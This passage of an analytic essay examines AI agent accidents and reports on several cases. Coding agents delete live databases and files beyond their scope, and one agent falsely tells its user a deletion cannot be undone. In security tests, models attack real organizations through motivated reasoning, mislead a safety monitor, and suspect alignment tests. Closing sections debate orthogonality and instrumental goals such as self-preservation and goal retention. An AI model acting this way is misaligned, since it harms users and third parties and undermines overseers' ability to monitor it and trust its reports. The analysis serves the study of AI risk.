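A misreading doesn't always imply a lack of understanding. A demolition crew with the wrong address on its paperwork may understand demolition perfectly well. But in these four cases, the agent could have found out the truth with very little effort. It could have listed the new folder, read Railway's documentation, looked up which database the address belonged to, or asked Windows which folders were junctions. (Agents have also gone ahead despite evidence that a system was real, as Anthropic's did in several security tests in 2026, but that is a different failing.)

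An agent can't check everything, because a program that verified every fact before every command would never finish. Suppose that an action rests on a misreading with probability *p*, that the resulting accident would cost *L*, and that a check costs *c* and always catches the mistake. The check is worth making if

*pL* > *c*.

If one action in 100,000 rests on a misreading and a check costs ten cents, checking is worth the money only when the possible loss is more than $10,000. That would justify a check for a company's only customer database, but not for a scratch file. To apply this rule, an agent has to estimate the possible loss, so it needs to know roughly what the data is for and who would miss it. Without that knowledge, it can't tell which mistakes to guard against, even if it knows exactly how often it is wrong.

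Estimating *L* takes functional understanding, and giving it due weight takes some reflective understanding as well.

### What determines the size of the damage

The same misreading can cost someone a minute's work or a business. Let *R* be the amount of data an agent's permissions allow it to reach, *v* the speed at which it deletes, *t* the time until something stops it, and *b* the share of the deleted data that people can restore. The permanent loss is then

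min(*R*, *vt*) × (1 − *b*).

In the September case, the agent deleted about 470 live files per second. If the pace was steady and the developer had stopped the agent after ten seconds, he would still have lost about 4,700 files. At PocketOS, a single command deleted everything, so once the agent had sent it, watching closely would not have helped, and only *R* and *b* could limit the damage.

Slow damage can also grow large if nobody notices it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up a small database on a rented cloud service. The agent chose an enterprise-grade one at $375 a month, along with duplicate services, and gave no warning. The developer found out six months later from a bill of $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30.

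Permissions limit the damage an agent can do, whether or not it understands its situation. In October 2025 a user reported that Claude Code had tried to delete everything on his system, starting from the top-level folder. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs from each other, says the logs contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system folders. The operating system blocked those deletions because the agent didn't own the folders.

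Some users nonetheless give agents broad permissions. People can set Claude Code to ask before it takes certain actions, but some programmers prefer to let it decide more by itself, partly to save time (Fortune, 2026).

Whether an action can be undone can depend on how an agent carries it out. At the time of the PocketOS accident, someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent used Railway's programming interface, which deleted volumes without that delay. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there too, so the same deletion could now be undone within that time.

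Backups determine *b*, but only if the accident can't destroy them too. Crane's regular backups were in the same volume as the data and appeared to have been deleted with it. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of fires and hardware failures. The developer who lost 48,218 files had been using Git, but the agent also deleted Git's store of old versions. Git could still list the names of thousands of files, but it no longer had their contents.

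People also have to know that they can restore the data. During a 12-day experiment in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business network SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted data from the live database even though he had ordered a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. Dhaka Stream reports that the deleted data included records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the deletion, but he tried anyway and recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. If he had believed it, the agent's misreading would have made the loss permanent.

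Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion Lemkin reported and called it unacceptable. It's less clear that the agent misread its situation. It may have lost track of the freeze, or it may have had the instruction in its input and failed to follow it. Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced the explanation that it had "panicked instead of thinking", but this is no better evidence of the cause than the PocketOS agent's confession.

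### Ten accidents a day

A very reliable agent can cause many accidents if enough people use it. Suppose that 10,000 agents each take 100 risky actions a day, such as deleting files or changing settings on a live system, and that one action in 100,000 rests on a misreading that does damage. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is simple:

10,000 × 100 × 1/100,000 = 10 accidents a day.

On average, a person who uses one of these agents will have an accident about once every 1,000 days, or nearly three years. Until then the agent will seem trustworthy, and its user will have good reason to give it more access and to stop reading its requests for approval. Reading them carefully would be tedious, since 99,999 out of 100,000 would be fine.

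The agents' makers would have to reduce the error rate to about one in 365 million to get down to one accident a year if the agents were used just as much. Making deletions reversible is much easier. If people could fully restore the data after 99 out of 100 accidents, the same agents would cause one permanent loss every ten days instead of ten every day. Better models won't necessarily reduce the number of accidents. If the error rate halves while the number of risky actions grows tenfold, there are five times as many accidents.

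Accidents may also cluster, which an average of ten a day doesn't show. Unlike ten thousand human engineers, who make mostly different mistakes, ten thousand copies of one model have the same gaps. These gaps are most likely in rare situations, which a model learns least well. If an update changed what a common command does, many copies could misread it on the same morning. The model's makers can correct a shared flaw in every copy at once, but only after somebody has noticed the pattern.

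### What studies have measured

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the one in 100,000, at least for ordinary work. Researchers have instead measured how often agents do damage in situations designed to provoke it, and collected reports of real accidents.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, built 500 harmless-looking tasks in which an agent could easily do more than the user wanted. In one, a user casually asks for a folder to be tidied. Two of its five files are rubbish, but another, with an old-looking name, holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agent products tested deleted that file. Across about 7,500 runs, agents went beyond what the user had authorized in roughly 11%. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because when people rechecked a sample of 50 runs, they found that the agent had not exceeded its authorization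 in about a quarter of those the automatic test had flagged.

How often a model overstepped depended heavily on the software around it. Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing. The researchers had switched off the approval step in the more permissive products, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of that step than of which product is safer.

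Qu and colleagues also tried stating in the instructions what the agent was allowed to touch. One model in Claude Code overstepped 0% of the time when the instructions included this statement and 17.1% of the time when they didn't. In the larger set of tasks, where many other details also varied, the gap for that model shrank to 2.6 percentage points. It appears that agents can usually respect a stated boundary but are worse at working out one that the user took for granted. Qu and colleagues describe this as a problem of authorization, not capability, but working out what someone would obviously object to is itself an ability, and a fairly important part of understanding an instruction.

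In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which an agent completes its task but damages something else along the way. They had an AI system make small changes to the wording of ordinary programming tasks until an agent both completed the task and did a specific harm. For example, one task was to add the contents of a second file to a first and renumber the lines. The changed version also said that running the program twice shouldn't add the same lines again. One agent ensured this by emptying the second file, which nobody had asked it to change.

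Chen and colleagues kept the best 150 of 1,046 such tasks and gave them to four leading agents that had played no part in creating them. The agents completed 95% of the tasks, but in 58% they completed the task and also did the harm. The rate of doing both ranged from 51% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 72% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. These percentages don't describe everyday use, because they selected tasks on which an agent had already done harm. Some of the harms are also arguable, since the changed wording left room for interpretation. More worryingly, all four agents were stronger than the models used to build the tests, and they still did harm.

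*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from about 7,400 test cases, which cover violations such as deleting irrelevant files. Agents given tools and guidelines for avoiding misbehavior misbehaved up to 52% less on average, and they did their tasks as well as before.

Al Hasan and Biswas studied accidents outside the laboratory by reviewing 16,586 problem reports from users of AI programming tools, and confirmed 547 safety failures. They rated 326 of these as high or critical in severity, and 170 involved lost data. More than 65% occurred while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software, tasks that require it to change things. The reports can't be used to calculate how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many sessions went without incident, and most people who lose a file probably never report it.

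The security company Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases where AI agents did damage without any attacker. Cyera sells protection against such damage, and the count doesn't show how often agents cause it, so the figure needs further investigation.

### Bad permissions and missing backups

Many programmers who read these stories see no special problem with AI. In the PocketOS case, The Daily WTF, a website about programming blunders, criticized Railway's all-powerful tokens and PocketOS's decision to leave one in a file. The Stack called the Replit affair a social media storm in a teacup, since the backups worked and Lemkin had believed the agent when it said they wouldn't. Madden (2026) writes in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that these accidents "aren't really agent failures. They're tool failures." The post appears on the blog of Prisma, whose tool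 emptied the website's database in July, and promotes a new version of the tool that no longer has a reset command or a shadow database.

People also misread their situation and cause the same kind of damage. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, meant to clear a folder on a standby server but ran the command on the live one. He stopped it within a second or two, but it had already deleted most of the 300 gigabytes of data there. GitLab then found that several of its backup methods had not been working, and it lost about six hours of data.

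In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of an entire season of the television competition The Challenge Sverige. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a program director at the broadcaster, TV4, who blamed the "human factor" and said that it was "not AI". Either way, the raw footage survives but the backup failed, so the production company has to edit the season again from the beginning.

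The programmers are right that narrow permissions, delayed deletion and separate backups would have reduced the damage in every accident described here, and none of these measures requires improving the agent's understanding. Their account of the cause is less convincing. For years, Railway's programming interface had carried out deletions immediately, and companies' automated scripts had relied on that. But those scripts only did what they were written to do. The danger became acute when the caller was an agent that could decide, halfway through another job, that a deletion would help. The accident required both the broad token and the misreading, just as Knight Capital's loss required both a careless technician and a program that didn't keep count of the shares it had traded.

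Abdelwahab also argues that people who realize they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to keep going and may make things worse. Gemini CLI kept going and didn't detect its mistake in time. But in the July and September 2026 cases, the agents stopped and reported the damage without prompting. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that this difference isn't permanent.

No study cited here measures whether agents misread their situation more often per risky action than engineers do. Even if the rates were equal, agents would cause more accidents in total, because they take more actions in a day, and faster than anyone can follow.

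Applied to the sufficiency claim, the comparison with human error is a reason for concern, though people usually offer it as reassurance. If the damage depends mainly on what an agent can reach and whether anyone kept a copy, it depends relatively little on how much the agent understands, and a system with large gaps in its functional understanding can seriously harm a careless company. Backups also work best for data. No one can take back a bank transfer that a thief has spent, a confidential e-mail that its recipient has read, or a batch of medicine that a patient has taken. As agents get access to more of these things, *b* falls towards zero regardless of anyone's backup policy.

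## Agents that could recognize real consequences and acted anyway

The agents that deleted their users' files had missed facts that a quick check would have revealed. But in several security tests in 2026, Anthropic's models attacked real organizations after seeing strong evidence that the targets were real. The damage was local, but these incidents are unusually good evidence about understanding because researchers could restart a model from the middle of an incident, change what it had just read, and see whether it still attacked.

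Four incidents occurred during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access and didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database. In the other incidents, Claude Opus 4.7, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and an internal research model each broke into systems unrelated to the exercise.

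### From false beliefs to biased reasoning

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explained three of the incidents mainly as misreadings. The models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they reached were simulated, so the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment. If that explanation had been complete, the incidents would be the same kind of failure as the mistaken deletions, and better information would have prevented them.

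Some of the evidence already fit this explanation poorly. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, although that was the correct year.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named motivated reasoning and recklessness as the likely failures, but left open whether the models had worked out that they were on the real internet. On 9 September, Anthropic revised its original explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was Claude's own statements. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified what they were doing, and a willingness to keep working on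 a task even when this could hurt someone.

### The same evidence in and out of context

To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognize a real system, the researchers took each response its commands had received during the incident and showed it on its own to a separate copy of the model. They asked whether the response was evidence of a real or a simulated system, and the copies judged 79% of the responses to come from real systems. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly labeled such evidence as real for only three actions, about 1% of the total. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation for 72% of actions and ignored the question for the other 27%.

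This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the researchers asked the copies a direct question that nobody had asked the model during the incident. But the model's silence explains only about a quarter of the cases. In most cases, the model explicitly described as simulated what a copy would probably have called real.

The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the software, it acknowledged this possibility in up to about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by its 250th action and was close to zero when it published the software, around action 1,400. Later, the record of the run became too long and the software around the model replaced it with a summary for the second time, after which the figure immediately rose to about 40%. The outside world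 hadn't changed, so something in the accumulated record had probably been affecting the answers.

When the model admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it then said the environment was certainly simulated, and it stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5% a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%, though it had received no new information.

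Even a 1% chance of attacking a real company would have been a good reason to stop. If an attack would cost the company a million dollars, a 1% chance is an expected loss of $10,000, whereas stopping would only have meant failing the exercise.

### Changing the evidence

Anthropic then tested whether the evidence affected what the model did. It restarted Mythos 5 just before the model committed to its plan, and edited the preceding text to include signs of a real system. This raised the share of runs where the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside its test environment in about 45% of runs with or without these signs. Adding signs that the system was fake didn't change this rate either. In one run, the model wrote that it seemed to be dealing with the real repository or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

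When the researchers made a blunter edit, inserting a line that said the machine was live on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never continued by its original route. In 22% of these runs, it looked for a simulated way to publish the software instead.

The effect of an instruction depended heavily on how recent it was. Without a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% after one turn of its own activity, and in 40% after three turns, although nothing in those turns had cancelled the instruction.

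Anthropic gives several reasons for caution. Models don't write down everything that affects their decisions, and their answers depend on how people word the questions. An edited transcript can't perfectly reproduce the original situation, and a model that restarts halfway through an attack may continue partly because the attack is already in its record. Other language models did much of the scoring, and people couldn't check all of it. Anthropic is therefore more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate. The experiments on Mythos 5 described so far also come from one run of one exercise, so they are more useful for explaining that run than for predicting others.

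### A model that stopped and a model that assumed permission

The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and attacked. Later it recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope, and stopped.

But when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. Suppose that every further ten actions gave it another, independent 5.5% chance of stopping. The chance that it would stop within 100 actions would then be

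1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ ≈ 43%.

If whatever kept the agent going for the first ten actions also kept it going for the next ten, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Recognizing that the environment was real still affected this model's behavior. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one, but it always stopped when they started its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real. It also seemed willing to give up on its task, which it couldn't complete because its original target had shut down automatically. In another experiment, the researchers told it that it could end a broken task without penalty, and it did so every time within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times in its own incident, but the command to do so didn't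 work.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It wrote that it had found a real website with real users, but assumed it had permission to attack. It took the site to be part of the exercise because the site was reachable from the exercise and had nearly the same name as the fictional company. When asked, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real, and in 75% that it was authorized to access the system. When the researchers then asked who had authorized it, and whether the authorization covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

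Further evidence that the company was real made little difference. When the researchers added a registration record showing that the business was years old, the model interacted with the site in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and in most of those runs the model only read things. A firm note from the user reduced it to zero.

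Opus 4.7 could evidently act on a fact about permission when given one, but it questioned its authorization without prompting in only 1.5% of replays. Similarly, o1-preview could use information about a listener in the persuasion game but rarely asked for it.

### A second incident with Mythos 5

Misconfigured tests don't account for every incident. In July 2026, AISI tested Mythos 5 on a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone with no connection to the test. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI was initially unsure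 when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

AISI's researchers later recreated the situation without internet access, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They took the summary of the model's work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person, unrelated to the test. With about four added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 added, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

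Placement may explain why a single line stopped the model in Anthropic's experiment when 16 additions didn't in AISI's. Anthropic put its line in the last thing the model read before acting, whereas AISI's additions were scattered through a long summary that also contained the model's plans. This fits with the scope reminder losing its effect within a few turns.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, from more than one company, frequently attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. When the models attacked, they mentioned possible harm to real people or systems anywhere in their reasoning in only 11 to 57% of runs, depending on the model.

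### Failure to understand, motivated reasoning or indifference

Let *p* be the probability that the target is real, *H* the weight a system gives to harming real people, and *B* the value it puts on completing the exercise. A system that weighed these consistently would continue if

*B* > *pH*.

Plain statements that the target was real did stop Mythos 5 and the research model, and both often went looking for simulated targets instead. Strict indifference explains this poorly, because it would mean that *H* is zero and no evidence about the target should matter. Milder indifference fits better. If *H* were only 5% larger than *B*, for example, the system would stop only when *p* was above about 95%. It would ignore strong evidence and respond to near certainty, much as Mythos 5 did. A person who risked someone else's business for a practice exercise, despite a 90% chance that the business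 was real, would be extremely reckless.

Nothing suggests that the models wanted to do harm. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task. In the month's best-known incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how a test was scored.

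But a low *H* doesn't explain why Mythos 5 described the evidence so badly, because a system that hardly cared whether its targets were real could have said they probably were and carried on. Motivated reasoning does explain it. The term means only that a system's reasoning leans towards whatever conclusion lets it continue, which needn't involve feelings.

AISI's study contains the best evidence for this explanation. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's programming agent, and inferred that the maintainer was an AI system. But a human programmer who used that agent would have the same file, so its presence didn't make an AI maintainer more likely. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument like this one, and all of them favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often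 than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them.

A model's errors can all point the same way even if it has no bias towards finishing the task. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, and it notes that many of their training environments are simulations, which may lead them to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. A strong assumption like this would also make a model explain away contrary evidence. It doesn't so easily explain why Mythos 5 became more confident when somebody asked why it was continuing, or why it admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the question was described as a private note and in 13% otherwise. There was a further hint from tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning referred to a simulation, the tools produced a description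 of something real. But they sometimes invent content, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive.

A training experiment is some evidence that the cause was pressure to finish the task. Anthropic took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and gave it more practice on a set of tasks. Some of these tasks were impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earned a reward on them only by accepting failure. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Practice at accepting failure probably taught it little about telling a real network from a fake one. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake.

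A reminder that worked 90% of the time worked only 40% of the time three turns later. Neither motivated reasoning nor recklessness explains the drop, because the model's task and the importance of other people's property hadn't changed. A failure to understand in context is a more convincing explanation. The model could recognize the relevant fact, but its own recent activity stopped that fact from influencing its decision. The same can happen to a person absorbed in a difficult job, though most people would remember for longer than three steps that someone else's property was off limits.

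Pressure to finish the task therefore probably distorted how Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence, and its concern for real targets was too weak and faded too quickly to make up for this. Opus 4.7's behavior is easier to explain because it read the evidence about its target correctly but hardly ever asked whether it had permission.

### What kind of understanding was missing

The models had a good deal of functional understanding. In runs lasting 10 to 34 hours, Mythos 5 worked its way around one obstacle after another, and it could usually recognize a real system when it considered the evidence separately. But this understanding had a gap, because a fact that a system can report but that doesn't affect its actions is only partly available to it. Dennett's distinction between knowledge in a system and knowledge to the system is too simple for this case, because Mythos 5, unlike the cuckoo, could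 state what it knew and reason about it, but didn't reliably use it when choosing an action.

The clearest gap was in reflective understanding. A person who found, as Mythos 5 did, that they needed money and a phone number to continue would probably have asked whether the exercise was still worth pursuing by these means. The incidents therefore support the claim that a system can cause local damage without reflective understanding. They offer little evidence that it could do so without functional understanding.

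These cases also show that an agent's misreading protects people only to a limited extent. Gemini CLI's false assumption about a folder ruined its plan, as Saba's argument would predict, but Mythos 5's false statements about a simulation didn't hinder it. In five cases, it noted that its next step, which was not itself harmful, would work whether the environment was real or simulated. If a mistake affects only other people, the agent can keep succeeding and may never have the failure that would correct it.

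### Models that suspect a test

If the models' mistake was to treat real systems as simulated, testing them in simulations is a problem because that belief is correct there. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Among the newer models, Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In all of those runs, the models correctly treated the environment, or the people in it, as fake.

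Believing that a target is fake makes an attack seem harmless, but suspecting an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its makers intend, gives the model a reason to behave well. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated exercises to see how often models would attack an outsider. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of such an attack in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, compared with 1% or less for Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. These results can't show whether the newer models are better behaved or better at noticing when they might be being tested.

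The models also gave different reasons for not completing an attack. Mythos 5 mainly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, while Opus 5 mainly wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. A model stopped only by practical obstacles may attack more often as it becomes more capable.

This uncertainty is growing. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. When a model suspects a test almost every time, testers get very little evidence of how it would act if it didn't.

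Monitoring models in ordinary use would help fill this gap, but biased reasoning can mislead a monitor as well. Anthropic gave the record of the Mythos 5 incident to a language model used to flag dangerous behavior after the fact. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, commands and results, it flagged about half.

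## Whether a system that cannot question its goals can threaten humanity

When Anthropic's models attacked real organizations during security tests, they worked around many obstacles but rarely weighed whether a practice exercise was worth the harm. A system can apparently do local damage without reflective understanding, but it might need such understanding to cause a catastrophe. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that a system able to escape human control would need a kind of intelligence that also lets it question its goals. If they are right, the planning objection might hold for reflective understanding even though it fails for conscious understanding.

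### Orthogonality and instrumental goals

The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. Bostrom (2012) named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he imagines a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and nearly every point is a possible agent. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a system whose urgent goal was to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

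Bostrom thinks the thesis seems strange only because we judge all minds by human ones. The brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill were nearly identical compared with the range of minds that could exist, though the two people strike us as very different. *Orthogonality*, a page on the website for the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that pursuing a goal for its own sake is almost never much harder than pursuing it as a means to something else. An engineer paid to work out how to make as many paperclips as possible would need the same skills as a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake.

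An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps with something else. Bostrom argues that some of these are useful for almost any final goal, including staying switched on, keeping one's final goal unchanged, becoming more capable and acquiring resources. A system doesn't need an instinct for any of them. He notes that people fill in tax returns because not doing so would interfere with most of what they want, though hardly anyone has a drive to do it. Even a machine with the modest goal of making exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, as long as nothing in its goal weighed against doing so.

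The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns that people often move from this to a much stronger claim, that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation in practice. The sufficiency claim needs only the weaker version, because it concerns what some system could do. But how much we should worry depends largely on the stronger version, which the weaker one doesn't support.

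### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the usual argument that AI threatens humanity from two premises. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To escape human control, a system must be able to widen its view of a problem and work out what is relevant in the new setting. This takes general intelligence.
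2. A system with general intelligence can also reflect on its goals and revise them.
3. Orthogonality therefore holds only for instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a goal and takes the goal as given.
4. If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises of the usual argument, the premise about goals is false. If it means instrumental intelligence in both, the premise about escaping control is false.
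5. If it means something different in each, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Chess programs beat every human player, but they threaten nobody because they know nothing about the world outside the board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that realizes it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and eventually that killing everyone is the safest way to win. Müller and Cannon point out that this computer becomes dangerous only by reasoning about things outside the game. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and general intelligence to a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

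They then imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. If the usual argument is right, this machine can have the thoughts in the left column but not those in the right.

| Thoughts the machine is supposed to have | Thoughts it is supposed to lack |
|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose. | Winning by better play is more honorable than winning by bribery. |
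| I cannot win if someone turns me off. | Some things are more important than my winning at Go. |
| Dominating the world would improve my chances. | Dominating the world may cause suffering and violate people's rights. |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances. | Killing all humans is bad, other things being equal. |

The right column is a selection from a list of ten thoughts that also includes "I am responsible for my actions" and the idea that some goals are better than others. A machine that can recognize that bribery and shutdown bear on a game of Go is already reasoning about things well outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why its reasoning should stop before it notices that some things matter more than Go, and they find the division between the columns arbitrary.

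But there is a fairly good reason for drawing the line there. A system that searches only for ways to win can test each thought by whether it changes which action is most likely to win. By that test, it has reason to consider the danger of being turned off, but not the thought that some things are more important than Go, even if it is true. Müller and Cannon's general is in the same position. She can abandon any battle because battles are a means to winning the war, but nothing in her job makes her ask whether her side ought to win, and many brilliant generals in history apparently never asked.

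Recent AI agents also suggest that the ability to look beyond a task doesn't always come with the ability to question its goal. Claude Mythos 5 looked well beyond its exercise for a phone number and money without stopping to question the exercise. This was a small step compared with taking over the world, so it doesn't show that a far more capable system would also fail to question its goal. But it makes it hard to argue that a system will doubt its goal whenever it looks beyond its task.

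Müller and Cannon conclude only that no one has given a sound argument from superintelligence to existential risk. They grant that purely instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly. They therefore accept that AI without reflective understanding can be dangerous when people supply its aim, and they don't rule out that such AI could threaten humanity.

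### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) rejects one possible reply to Müller and Cannon, that a dangerous machine would be unable to question its goals. He argues that a superintelligent machine outperforms people at virtually everything, so it must also be able to reason about ethics and goals. He also rejects the idea that it might revise its goals and then not act on the new ones, because he defines a machine's goal as whatever it acts to achieve.

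The remaining possibilities are that the machine never reflects on its final goal, or that it reflects on the goal without changing it. Häggström expects the machine to think about instrumental goals all the time, since finding good ones is a large part of being intelligent. He leaves open how often it would think about its final goal, but his main claim is that it would rarely change that goal when it did.

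Suppose a machine that maximizes paperclips wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing goals, and the only standard it has so far is the number of paperclips. Let *N(G)* be the number of paperclips it expects if it adopts goal *G*. It will switch only if

*N*(ecosystems) > *N*(paperclips).

A machine whose goal is to make paperclips will usually make fewer of them if its goal changes, so it keeps the goal it has. Bostrom therefore includes keeping one's final goal among the instrumental goals.

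Häggström also describes a case in which the machine would change its goal. A more powerful machine captures it and threatens to smash it, along with every paperclip the captor finds. If the captive adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems instead, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as large as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The captive compares the two outcomes and accepts. Bostrom gives another example, in which an agent makes keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it enough to do business with it.

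Häggström's machine can therefore question its final goal, and even give it up, but only for the sake of that same goal. It has only part of reflective understanding, because it can ask whether its goal is the right one but gives no weight to anything else that matters in the situation when it answers.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the machine has one fixed standard. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't recognize that, by some more fundamental measure, ecosystems were worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that, if it did, its goal had never really been to maximize paperclips. He later admitted that this is a little circular, because it assumes that such stable final goals are possible. People often don't know exactly what their final goals are, if they have any, and it is far from clear that a language model has a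 single fixed one. The argument shows that a machine with a fixed standard could be stable, but not that developers are likely to build one.

### Whether a moral thought must change a goal

Häggström observes that when Müller and Cannon ask whether a thought is "accessible" to the Go machine, they could be asking whether the machine can consider the thought or whether it can conclude that the thought is true. Greater intelligence makes it easier to consider whether the moon is made of green cheese but harder to conclude that it is. He argues that "killing all humans has negative utility" is likewise false for a machine whose only measure of utility is games won.

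This seems strained, because a machine that clever would know that people mean something else by the sentence. Häggström's better reply is to spell out what they mean. They might mean that killing everyone would break more of the Ten Commandments, or that it would leave the world with less pleasure and more suffering. The machine could agree with either statement and carry on, since neither has anything to do with winning at Go.

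Some of the thoughts on Müller and Cannon's list combine a fact with a recommendation. One is that stabbing the opponent would hurt her and should therefore be avoided, other things being equal. A machine that could outmaneuver people would have to know that stabbing hurts. But even in people, knowing that an act hurts someone doesn't automatically bring with it the recommendation to avoid it. Häggström mentions a heroin addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for his next dose, presumably knowing what he is doing to her.

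Müller and Cannon reply that people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This is true, but it only shows that a moral thought can change a goal. To conclude that no sufficiently capable system could be a threat, we would need moral reflection to change the goals of every such system before it did damage.

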